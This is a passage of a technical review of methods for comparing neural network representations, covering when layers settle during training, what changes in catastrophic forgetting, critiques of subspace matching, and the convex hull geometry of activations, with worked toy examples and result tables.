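Even where early layers settle first, the reason is unclear. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that published explanations conflict. Early layers might stop changing because they have reached their best state or because their gradients have become too small to move them, and both would produce the same similarity curve.

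### Language models

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found the opposite order in an early study of language models. They trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words and symbols from Wikipedia, and the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger dataset may explain the difference from earlier results. Because the network had only two layers, the upper one was also the top layer, where Raghu and colleagues had already found an exception to the bottom-up order.

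To study what the model learns, Saphra and Lopez also compared it with networks trained to predict known properties of the next word. The model was most similar to a network that predicted parts of speech. It was least similar to one that predicted the topic of the article, and this similarity was also the slowest to stabilise. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels, and the language model was consistently more similar to the shuffled version of the topic network than to the real one. Two language models with different starting weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64, so a score far below 1 can still be close to the practical maximum.

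Evidence from transformers mostly supports the bottom-up order. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to compare checkpoints of five models from the Pythia family of open language models with their final states. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier layers settled faster at every size, but later layers caught up sooner in the larger models. After 20% of training, the average CKA score in the largest model was 0.8 for MLP layers and 0.7 for attention layers, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest.

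Layers whose weights used more of the available dimensions also tended to converge earlier. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe this only as a correlation, and they don't know whether increasing the number of dimensions in use would make a layer converge faster.

A different measure suggests that layers settle in a similar order but much later in training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer by a dictionary of activation patterns and compares the dictionaries from different checkpoints. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers settled before the end of training, and only in the last third. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after an initial phase and that its middle layers changed most. It measured properties of each layer separately, such as how much the layer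 compresses a text, so its evidence doesn't depend on a similarity score.

The exception for the top of the network may have a counterpart in these models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next word. In three Pythia models, this layer's weights reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, another open model, the reorganisation peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase. The OLMo-2-7B layer was still learning after this peak, since most of the features identified in it emerged late.

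### What changes when a network forgets?

Networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on a new task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task. In three network designs, the lower layers stayed much the same while the higher layers changed substantially.

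A change in activations doesn't prove that the change caused the forgetting, so the researchers also intervened on the layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the lowest ones. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the CKA scores alone that forgetting happens mainly in the higher layers.

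Two common remedies for forgetting, penalising changes to important weights and mixing in examples from the old task, work largely by keeping the higher layers stable. However, Ramasesh and colleagues describe a method that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in those layers. A network can therefore have low similarity to its earlier version without having forgotten the old task.

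*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers and receives rewards for correct ones. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Similarity to the original model on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, measured with a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

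The amount of change inside the network predicted forgetting poorly. In a small image network, the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence, which measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task, explained 96%, but only 71% in language models. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change in activations by plain distances, which can be large even when the geometry stays the same. They didn't test whether the CKA variant predicted forgetting better.

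*PRISM* (2026) found even smaller changes from reinforcement learning. It used CKA to follow language models through mid-training (an extra training stage on selected data) and then through reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed the final layer most, with a CKA of about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning then left CKA above 0.998 for all three models and all three kinds of text. The models still solved more problems afterwards, so a CKA this close to 1 doesn't rule out a useful change in behaviour.

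## Does subspace matching measure similarity?

Canonical correlation can find a pattern of activity that two layers share, but it doesn't show which neurons carry that pattern. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed a method to identify those neurons by finding a group in each network such that either group can reproduce the other's activations through weighted sums. When they applied it to image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, most convolutional layers had almost nothing in common. They found this surprising and left open whether the networks really differ that much or whether the method is a poor test of similarity.

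The method builds on Li and colleagues' work on pairing neurons, which used a separate technique for each kind of relation (one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many). Wang and colleagues thought this somewhat heuristic and wanted one theory that covered every case.

### Matches between groups of neurons

Subspace matching is based on the fact that each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. A layer could therefore get the same information from any two groups of neurons whose activations have the same span.

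Let S be a group of neurons from one network and T a group from the other. The pair (S, T) is an ε-approximate match if

- dist(z, span of T) ≤ ε‖z‖ for every activation vector z in S, and
- dist(z, span of S) ≤ ε‖z‖ for every activation vector z in T.

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the neuron's vector, and the distance is the length of the remainder after subtracting the best-fitting weighted sum of the other group's vectors. The tolerance ε is at least 0 and less than 1. At ε = 0, the match is exact and the two spans are identical. At ε = 0.5, the remainder can be up to half as long as the neuron's vector, so the fit must account for at least 75% of the squared length.

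Combining two matches always gives another match, because adding neurons to a group can only bring its span closer to a given vector. There is therefore a single largest match, the maximum match, which contains all the others. The similarity score is the share of neurons that belong to it:

s(ε) = (matched neurons in both layers) / (all neurons in both layers).

Wang and colleagues find the maximum match by pruning:

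1. Start with all the neurons in both layers.
2. Remove each neuron of the first layer that is too far from the span of the second layer's remaining neurons.
3. Remove each neuron of the second layer that is too far from the span of the first layer's remaining neurons.
4. Repeat until no more neurons drop out.

Pruning never removes a neuron that belongs to a match, because its partners are still present and keep it within the tolerance. The neurons left at the end satisfy the definition, so they form the maximum match. Each round removes at least one neuron, which keeps the procedure fast. (The published pseudocode compares the distance with ε instead of ε‖z‖, so it fits the definition only if every activation vector has length 1.)

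In the toy pair, network A has the activation vectors (1,1,0) and (0,1,0), and network B has (1,0,1) and (0,0,1). Both of A's neurons drop out of the match because their second entry is 1, while every vector in the span of B's neurons has 0 there. B's neurons then drop out too, because no A neurons remain to reconstruct them. The exact score is 0 even though the two networks have identical outputs, and it stays at 0 until the tolerance ε is loosened to about 0.87.

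### Simple matches

The maximum match could consist of many matching pairs of neurons, or of one large group that matches only as a whole. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that isn't a union of smaller matches. They prove that every match is a union of simple matches (the decomposition theorem). If a match isn't simple, it is a union of smaller matches, and we can split those in the same way until only simple ones remain.

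Simple matches can overlap or contain one another, so they are not always separate building blocks. Suppose the first network has neurons (1,0) and (0,1), and the second has (1,0) and (1,1). The two copies of (1,0) form a simple match. All four neurons together form another, because (0,1) and (1,1) match only when the first pair is included. A match may also decompose into simple matches in more than one way.

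Simple exact matches are easy to find if no neuron in either layer is a weighted sum of the others in that layer. In that case, the neurons common to two exact matches also form an exact match, so each matched neuron has a unique smallest exact match containing it. These smallest matches are the simple matches, so there are no more simple matches than neurons.

With a tolerance above zero, this no longer holds. Wang and colleagues construct two layers of n neurons, where n is a power of two, in which a group of corresponding neurons forms a match only if it includes at least half of each layer. Every choice of exactly half the neurons is then a simple match, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ simple matches when n is 64.

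This construction also weakens their suggestion that if all the simple matches are large, the networks have learned different representations, at least in detail. In the 64-neuron case with ε = 0.3, each neuron has a counterpart in the other network with a cosine similarity of about 0.91. These pairs just miss the tolerance, and the smallest match has 32 neurons from each network. Small matches can therefore be absent because many close pairs fall slightly outside the tolerance.

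### Almost no match in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets, two common families of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and a VGG16 on ImageNet. For each experiment they trained five networks from different starting weights and averaged the score over all pairs. In convolutional layers they treated each channel as a neuron and sampled its activations at random from all validation images and grid positions. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 91% to 95% of validation images correctly.

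Most convolutional layers had very low scores, almost zero in the deeper networks. The scores varied little from pair to pair, so an unlucky choice of starting weights can't explain them. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the ImageNet network, the layers near the output didn't match, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's lower accuracy.

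Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement near the input partly to the small number of weights in each early filter. The first layer of a standard VGG has 64 neurons, each applying a 3-by-3 filter to three colour channels. Before the ReLU, all 64 activation vectors are therefore weighted sums of the same 27 pixel patterns, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, two such layers would normally match perfectly before the ReLU, even if neither had been trained. Wang and colleagues measured activations after the ReLU, where this exact relation no longer holds, but some of the agreement may still come from the small number of weights.

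They argue that two accurate networks must have similar outputs, so the layers just before the output must be similar too. The toy pair is a counterexample, with identical outputs and no match in the layer before. The argument works better if activations in the late layer depend on little besides the image's class. Suppose every image of a class produces the same activations and both networks sort the images identically. With ten classes, each neuron's activation vector is then a weighted sum of ten class patterns. If each layer has at least ten neurons with sufficiently varied responses, the two layers have the same span and the score is 1.

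This idealised case also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that layers near the output had a large maximum match but very few small simple matches. If neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of ten class patterns, a match requires ten neurons from each network. Small simple matches were also rare near the input. They conclude that almost no single neuron or small group learns the same representation in both networks. They did find a few small matches in fully connected layers, and they displayed the images that most excited those neurons.

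They also compared networks before training and found some similarity between two untrained networks, but much less between a trained network and its own untrained state. They suggest that untrained networks match because their weights come from the same random distribution.

Another possible reason is that the method doesn't centre the activations, so the length of a neuron's activation vector includes the contribution of its mean. For example, if two ReLU neurons both have a mean activation of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, each vector is only 0.14 of its length away from the other's span, even if their variations are unrelated. They therefore count as a match at ε = 0.15. Centring would remove this false agreement.

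### Johnson's objection

Johnson (2019) replies in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* that two networks can have identical outputs and still have no match in a hidden layer. We can think of a network as a chain of functions, and there is usually more than one way to break the same overall function into steps, so the intermediate results can differ even when the final one is the same.

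His example has two small networks, each with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, and no biases. Both networks receive the inputs (1,1) and (−1,−1), and both use the same output weights, which subtract the second hidden activation from the first and give the result twice. The hidden weights are

- first network: [1 0; 0 1]
- second network: [1 0; 0 −1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Johnson states that both networks output zero for both inputs, but the second one doesn't. For the input (1,1), its hidden activations are (1,0) and its output is (1,1). For (−1,−1), they are (0,1) and the output is (−1,−1).

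The hidden layers also have a match. Both neurons of the first network have the activation vector (1,0), while the second network's neurons have (1,0) and (0,1). Three of the four neurons belong to the maximum match, so the score is 0.75, not 0.

Changing the second network's hidden weights to [−1 0; 0 −1] corrects the example. Both of its neurons then have an activation of 0 for the input (1,1) and 1 for (−1,−1). Their activation vectors are both (0,1), which is orthogonal to the first network's, so there is no match at any tolerance. The hidden activations now cancel in both networks, so every output is zero.

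This restores Johnson's point, but the networks agree only because both output zero on the chosen inputs. On another input, (1,0), the first network outputs (1,1) and the second outputs zero. The toy pair is a more convincing example because its shared output differs between inputs.

Johnson's second argument is that the hidden layers in his example span isomorphic subspaces. Both subspaces are lines, so he suggests treating the representations as identical. This is weak evidence of similarity, since any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic. By that standard, a trained layer would be the same as a layer of random numbers if both had 512 independent neurons. An isomorphism also need not match activations produced by the same input. In the corrected example, one network's neurons are active only for the first input and the other's only for the second.

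### The score depends on the choice of neurons

A stronger objection is that the score can change even when both spans stay the same. In network A, we can replace h1 and h2 with h1 − h2 and h2, which gives the activation vectors (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). In network B, we can replace g1 and g2 with g1 − g2 and g2, which gives (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). In each network, adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the change. But both networks now have a neuron with the activations (1,0,0), so these two neurons match.

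| Vectors for A | Vectors for B | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), (0,1,0) | (1,0,1), (0,0,1) | 0 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | (1,0,0), (0,0,1) | 0.5 |
| h1, h2 and the constant (1,1,1) | g1, g2 and the same constant | 1 |

The first two rows describe the same pair of spans. Wang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that only the span matters to the next layer, but their score also depends on how the neurons divide up that span. Klabunde and colleagues list the score as invariant to invertible linear maps because such maps don't alter the subspaces. These maps preserve the span of a whole layer, but they alter the spans of smaller groups of neurons, which the method also uses. Kornblith and colleagues more accurately classify the method as a way of aligning neurons.

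In the last row, each layer also includes a constant vector to represent the next layer's bias. Wang and colleagues appeal to the affine transformation that follows a layer, which includes a bias, but they leave the bias out of their spans. With the constant, both toy layers span the whole three-dimensional space and the score is 1. This is trivial on three inputs, because any three independent vectors span that space. The agreement would be meaningful if the relations g1 = 1 − h2 and g2 = 1 − h1 also held on many more inputs.

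If two layers have p and q neurons with linearly independent activations, and their spans have r dimensions in common, the exact score can't exceed 2r/(p + q). Some choices of neurons for the same spans reach this limit, but almost all others give 0 unless the spans are identical.

Allowing some tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two layers of 512 neurons have 256 dimensions in common, and each layer's remaining dimensions are at right angles to the other layer. If each neuron is a random mixture of all its layer's dimensions in equal strength, its distance from the other layer's span is about 0.71 of its length, so the score at ε = 0.5 is 0 even though the layers share half their dimensions. If they share 80% instead, the distance falls to about 0.45 and the score rises to 1. The mean canonical correlation would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

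Rotation can raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, network C has neurons 10s and r, and network D has neurons 10s and t, where s, r and t are uncorrelated patterns. Their score is 0.5 for any tolerance ε below 1, because only the shared signal matches. If we rotate each layer by 45 degrees, the neurons become proportional to 10s + r and 10s − r in C, and to 10s + t and 10s − t in D. Each neuron's distance from the other layer's span is now about 0.0995 of its length, so the score rises to 1 at ε = 0.1 and falls to 0 at ε = 0.05.

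A reviewer raised a similar problem before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, 2018), the reviewer imagined two layers in which a weighted sum of all the neurons in one equals a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other, although no smaller groups match. The toy pair is a more extreme case, because h1 − h2 equals g1 − g2 and yet even the full layers don't match. The reviewer also asked how to interpret ε and how large the maximum match must be for two layers to count as similar, but the published paper sets no threshold.

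### What a low score means

A low score shows that few neurons belong to groups that can reproduce each other within the chosen tolerance. It doesn't show that the layers contain different information, or even that one layer is a poor predictor of the other. Suppose layer A has a single neuron with activations (1,0,0), and layer B has two neurons, g1 and g2, where g1 − g2 = (1,0,0). Neither g1 nor g2 is a multiple of A's neuron, so both drop out and A's neuron has no match left. The score is 0 even though A is an exact linear function of B.

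A high score at a small tolerance is more informative, as long as there are many more inputs than neurons and the score isn't due to large average activations. Each matched neuron is then nearly a weighted sum of neurons in the other network.

The method's dependence on neurons may be defensible. The score doesn't change if we reorder the neurons or multiply each by its own non-zero number. Godfrey and colleagues showed that, in a ReLU network, reordering and positive rescaling are the linear changes before the nonlinearity that a later layer can generally undo. Subspace matching may therefore be a reasonable way to test whether two ReLU networks divide information among their neurons in the same way, which is a narrower question than whether they have learned the same thing.

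### Later uses and replies

Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, asked whether training a network to recognise objects leads to a unique representation. If it doesn't, a trained network is a less reliable model of the inferotemporal cortex, the brain region that supports object recognition. They cited the tiny maximum matches Wang and colleagues found as a sign that most neurons in one network are not even approximately linear functions of the other network's neurons.

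That conclusion doesn't follow, because a neuron can drop out of the match even if the other layer predicts it perfectly. Dong and colleagues also found considerable linear agreement in their own experiments. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and predicted one network's second-to-last layer from the other's. On average, the predictions explained between 63% and 88% of the variance on CIFAR-10, depending on the design, and between 54% and 66% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

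Converting the CIFAR-10 figures into distances gives an unexplained part between 0.35 and 0.61 of a centred neuron's length. A typical neuron would therefore fail a tolerance of 0.3 even with the whole of the other layer available. So two layers can score near zero at a strict tolerance even when one predicts most of the variance in the other. However, these weren't the networks Wang and colleagues tested, and the comparison involved only a late layer.

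An experiment that connected trained networks directly gives better evidence about the middle layers. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined the first part of one image network to the remaining part of another through a single affine layer, and trained only that layer. With 20-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the second network for most choices of layer. Even the worst connection, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the second network's accuracy.

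So a linear map plus a constant can supply most of what the second network needs, even in the kinds of layers where subspace matching finds almost no matches. The connecting layer can discard any activity that doesn't affect the classification, so this doesn't show that the two spans are nearly equal. Fitting the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's activations, instead of training it on the task, worked less well and failed badly at several layers.

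In *Transferred Discrepancy* (2020), Feng, Zhai and colleagues, including Liwei Wang, took up the question Wang and colleagues had left open of how to find a better measure. They noted that maximum matching had made networks with different starting weights look completely different, whereas centred kernel alignment made them look almost identical. They proposed comparing what two layers can be used for, by training a separate readout on each layer for a given task and measuring how much the two sets of predictions differ.

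With linear readouts and squared error, this discrepancy depends only on the layers' spans. Suppose we train readouts without a bias on the toy pair. If the target is (1,0,0), both networks predict it exactly and the discrepancy is 0. If the target is (0,1,0), network A predicts it exactly but network B's best prediction is zero for every input, so the mean squared difference is 1/3. Replacing the neurons with others that have the same spans changes neither result.

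The answer now depends on the task, which Feng and colleagues consider an advantage. Averaging over tasks leads back to canonical correlation. For two layers of p neurons and random tasks built from weighted sums of both layers' activations, they prove that the expected discrepancy is

2p/(p + 2) × (1 − mean squared canonical correlation).

In experiments on real tasks, networks with different starting weights still made somewhat different predictions. These predictions differed less when the networks had trained with kinds of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) that also improved performance on new data.

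## What can the convex hull of activations reveal?

In *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) study the region of a layer's activation space that each class of inputs occupies. They describe this region by its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations of a class. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Their method describes one network at a time and doesn't give a score for comparing two.

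### Measuring the distance to a hull

A hull consists of every weighted average of its points, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The distance from a point v to the hull of the points x₁ to x_S is therefore

d(v) = minimum of ‖v − (α₁x₁ + … + α_S x_S)‖, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_S = 1.

Finding the weights is a quadratic program, because the squared distance is quadratic in the weights and the constraints are linear. Standard algorithms solve such problems even with many neurons. If the minimum distance is zero, v belongs to the hull. A data point is a corner of the hull if it lies outside the hull of all the other points.

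In the toy pair, network A's activations on the three inputs form a triangle with corners at (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0). A fourth input with activations (0,1) would be 0.71 from the triangle's nearest point, (½,½), which is the average of the activations for inputs 2 and 3. An input with activations (½,¼) would be inside the triangle, so its distance would be zero.

An exact description of a hull lists its flat faces, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, take 1,024 axes and put a point one unit from the origin in both directions along each. These 2,048 points have a hull with 2¹⁰²⁴ faces, or about 10³⁰⁸. Jia and colleagues therefore look for a short list of corners whose hull comes within a distance ε of every point:

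1. Use a fast but rough method to choose a starting set of corners.
2. Add whichever remaining point most reduces the largest distance from any point to the hull of the chosen set.
3. Remove any chosen point that now lies inside the hull of the others.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no point is more than ε from the hull.

The second step is greedy, meaning it makes the best single addition without looking ahead. It is slow at first because it has to test every candidate against every remaining point. The rough starting set cut the time on one two-dimensional toy dataset from 2,075 seconds to 9.

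Testing whether a point is inside a hull takes much less work than describing the hull. In *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021), the fastest algorithm took about 12 minutes to test whether 10,000 MNIST images were inside the hull of a training set of 60,000. The algorithm stops as soon as it establishes that an image is outside. Computing the exact distances to the hull took almost nine hours.

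Applying an invertible linear map to a layer doesn't change which points are inside a hull, because each point inside is still the same weighted average of the points that define the hull. But the map can change a point's distances to different hulls, and therefore which hull is nearest. Only rotation and uniform scaling always preserve the order of these distances.

### Four findings

Jia and colleagues trained one network on each of four datasets. Each network had four fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Two of the datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10. The other two, FOS-CS-5 and GOOGLE-8, came from a large graph of academic papers, authors and venues, with each item converted into a list of 64 numbers. The training sets had 50,000 or 55,000 items and the test sets 10,000. There were four main findings:

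- Every activation vector was a corner of its own class's hull, in every layer.
- No activation vector was inside the hull of a different class.
- The distances between members of a class generally had a single peak, which Jia and colleagues take to mean that a class doesn't split into many distant clusters.
- Classes whose members were far from one another also tended to be far from other classes.

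They hypothesize from these results that each class occupies its own orbit on a set of concentric spheres. They also suggest that the networks may learn a different thing from each input, since no activation vector is a weighted average of others in its class.

The last two findings are weak evidence about structure. If a class consisted of 50 equal, equally spaced clusters, 98% of the pairs of its members would be in different clusters, so the histogram would still have one dominant peak. The link between distances within and between classes is partly arithmetic. If V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of two classes' members from their class means, and D is the distance between the means, then the average squared distance is about 2V₁ within the first class and V₁ + V₂ + D² between the classes, so a large spread in the first class raises both.

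### Random points are corners too

The first finding seems to say something about learning, but random points would give the same result. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, consider N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. All of them are corners of their hull with a probability of at least 99% if

N² < (0.02/3) × 2^(d/2).

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. A flat cut just below a typical point therefore removes a cap so small that it probably contains no other point. If it contains none, the point is a corner of the convex hull. The classes in these datasets have 5,000 to 10,000 training points on average. By the formula, 64 dimensions are enough for 5,000 points, 100 dimensions for 2.7 million, and 1,024 dimensions for about 10⁷⁶.

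Real activations don't fill a ball uniformly, but the result holds even for distributions that are far from uniform. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, give an example in 200 dimensions where the points can be up to 10²⁵ times as dense in some places as uniformly distributed points. With 99% probability, more than 8 million such points are all corners of their convex hull. The theorem does not cover points that all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, because their density in the full space is unbounded.

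The second finding holds without a network, at least for test images. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested the raw pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that every test image lies outside the convex hull of the whole training set. That hull contains each class's hull, so no test image lies inside the wrong class's hull.

The second finding also doesn't show that a network can tell the classes apart. The CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 53.4% of the test images, yet none of them was inside another class's hull.

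In the last hidden layer, part of the finding follows from training accuracy. The region in which the output layer prefers a given class is convex. If the network classifies all of that class's training points correctly, this region contains their whole hull, so the hull can't include any point that the network assigns to another class. The MNIST network had a training accuracy of 100%, so its class hulls can't overlap in that layer. A linear program can check fairly easily whether two hulls overlap, because they are disjoint exactly when a flat boundary separates the two sets of points. Jia and colleagues left open whether the hulls overlap because they thought this was computationally infeasible to check.

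### Which dimensions count?

Layers often use far fewer dimensions than they have neurons. Raghu and colleagues, for instance, kept nearly all of a network's accuracy with 25 directions out of 512. This might suggest that most points are inside the hull, as they would be if thousands of points filled a flat space of only a few dimensions.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi on how many points it takes for their convex hull to contain a new one. The theorem covers points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to be inside the hull of N earlier ones if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certain to be outside if N is smaller. By this rule, 50,000 points are enough for up to about 42 dimensions, while 100 dimensions would take about 10¹³. These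 figures are rough, because the theorem describes a limit and real data aren't uniform.

The relevant dimension here is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. For example, one number is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the circle curves through two dimensions, so every point sampled from it is a corner of the hull, however many there are. Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a one-dimensional path that bends through more and more dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path bent through. The items in FOS-CS-5 and GOOGLE-8 start with at most 64 dimensions, but a layer's nonlinearity can bend them through many more.

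Directions with very little variance also affect which points are corners of the hull. Shrinking a direction to a thousandth of its size is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change which points are corners. Canonical correlation has the same weakness. A layer could have 99% of its variance in 25 directions and still have every point as a corner because of tiny differences in the other directions. The first finding is therefore not evidence against a low effective dimension.

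Balestriero and colleagues also tested random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet18. The table gives the share of test images whose activations fall inside the convex hull of the training activations, for a network with random weights and for one trained on ImageNet.

| Images | Network | 10 neurons | 20 neurons | 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Untrained | 94% | 21% | 0% |
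| MNIST | Trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untrained | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The number of neurons matters much more than training. Training made a clear difference only for MNIST, where the results also varied widely between selections (52 ± 17% for 20 neurons).

### Inside, outside or merely close

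These results are part of a debate about whether networks interpolate between training examples or extrapolate beyond them. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two by whether a point lies inside the hull, but notes that this test becomes useless when the data have more dimensions than points. Balestriero and colleagues use the same definition and conclude that current networks almost always extrapolate. They also conclude that being inside the hull is not a good indicator of generalization, since these networks work well anyway.

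In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that the hull should be measured in the curved, low-dimensional space underlying the activations. To find that space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders to compress the 128 activations of a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations from those numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in this space nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

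This doesn't settle the dispute, because the result again depends mostly on the number of dimensions. With tens of thousands of training points in four or eight dimensions, most new points would be inside the convex hull regardless of what the network had learned. Nonlinear compression can also move corners into the interior. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, and many of the corners ended up in the middle of the drawings.

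Bonnasse-Gahot's second experiment is more informative. It used 16 numbers instead of eight, which put about half the test images inside the hull, so it could test whether being inside predicted correct classification. Being inside was an unreliable predictor. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better one, with closer images more likely to be classified correctly. For some distance measures, this pattern did not hold in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the kind of network Jia and colleagues used. The fully connected networks in this experiment also performed poorly.

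Measuring how far a point is from the hull also gives more information than checking whether it is inside. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, the test images were still outside the training hull, but orders of magnitude farther away. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) later examined the 64-neuron last hidden layer of a 20-layer ResNet. All the CIFAR-10 test images were outside the training hull there too, but 78.3% of them were closer to the hull than to the nearest point where the network's classification would change.

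Yousefzadeh then moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull. In the 64-neuron layer this didn't change the network's accuracy, but in pixel space it lowered accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The training images that define the nearest point had the same label as the test image 78% of the time in the layer, compared with 27% in pixel space. Unlike the membership results, these comparisons show that the network affects how the images are arranged.

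### Classifying by the nearest hull

Jia and colleagues used the distances to build a classifier that assigns a new input to the class whose hull is nearest to the input's activations. The table compares the classifier's test accuracy in each layer with that of the network and of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that labels an input by the most similar training examples. The researchers ran k-nearest neighbours directly on the datasets, without a network.

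| Dataset | Network | Nearest neighbours | Hulls, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.8% | 96.8% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 50.8% | 49.4% |
| FOS-CS-5 | 59.4% | 63.8% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| GOOGLE-8 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The hulls beat the network in 14 of the 16 comparisons, in some cases by a large margin. On GOOGLE-8, the hulls from the first two layers do worse than the network, which contradicts the paper's statement that the hulls win on every test set in all four layers.

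However, nearest neighbours did better than the network on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments reached 91% to 95% accuracy, about twice this network's.

It is also unclear how much the hulls' success depends on the network's activations, because Jia and colleagues did not test hulls on the raw inputs. On MNIST, Yousefzadeh and Huang (2020), in *Using Wavelets and Spectral Methods to Study Patterns in Image-Classification Datasets*, report more than 97% accuracy using only hull distances between images processed with wavelets, which are fixed filters that need no training. On raw pixels, *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* reports 98.5%. This is at least as accurate as hulls built from any of the network's four layers, and clearly more accurate than those built from the fourth. For MNIST, then, the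 hulls' success is evidence about the images, not about what the network learned.

The other datasets need the same test on raw inputs. An untrained network would be another useful baseline, since random layers can also preserve much of the arrangement of their inputs. Finding out whether hulls are better than simpler classifiers would require running nearest neighbours and the other standard methods on the same activations. Repeating the training from different starting weights would show how much the figures vary.

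Accuracy fell with depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so Jia and colleagues suggest keeping only the network's first layer. On GOOGLE-8, however, accuracy rose with depth. Removing layers also wouldn't necessarily reduce the memory or computation the system needs, because the classifier has to store the training activations and solve one quadratic program per class for every new input.

### A sign of overfitting?

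Jia and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that the hulls give a more reliable measure of accuracy during training, which could help to judge whether a network overfits. They base this on a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network had 94.7% accuracy on its training data and 46.6% on test data, a gap of 48.1 percentage points. With hulls in the fourth layer, accuracy was 62.3% on training data and 49.4% on test data, a gap of 12.9 points. On FOS-CS-5, the gap shrank from 20.3 points to 6.4.

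But the two training accuracies measure different things. The network's is its accuracy on examples it has already learned from. For the hulls, Jia and colleagues removed each training point before building the hulls that classify it. They had to do this because otherwise every training point would be at a distance of zero from its own class's hull and, by their second finding, at a positive distance from all the others. The hulls' training accuracy would then be exactly 100%, and their CIFAR-10 gap in the fourth layer would be 50.6 points, slightly larger than the network's. The hulls' smaller gap comes from leaving points out and doesn't show that they overfit less.

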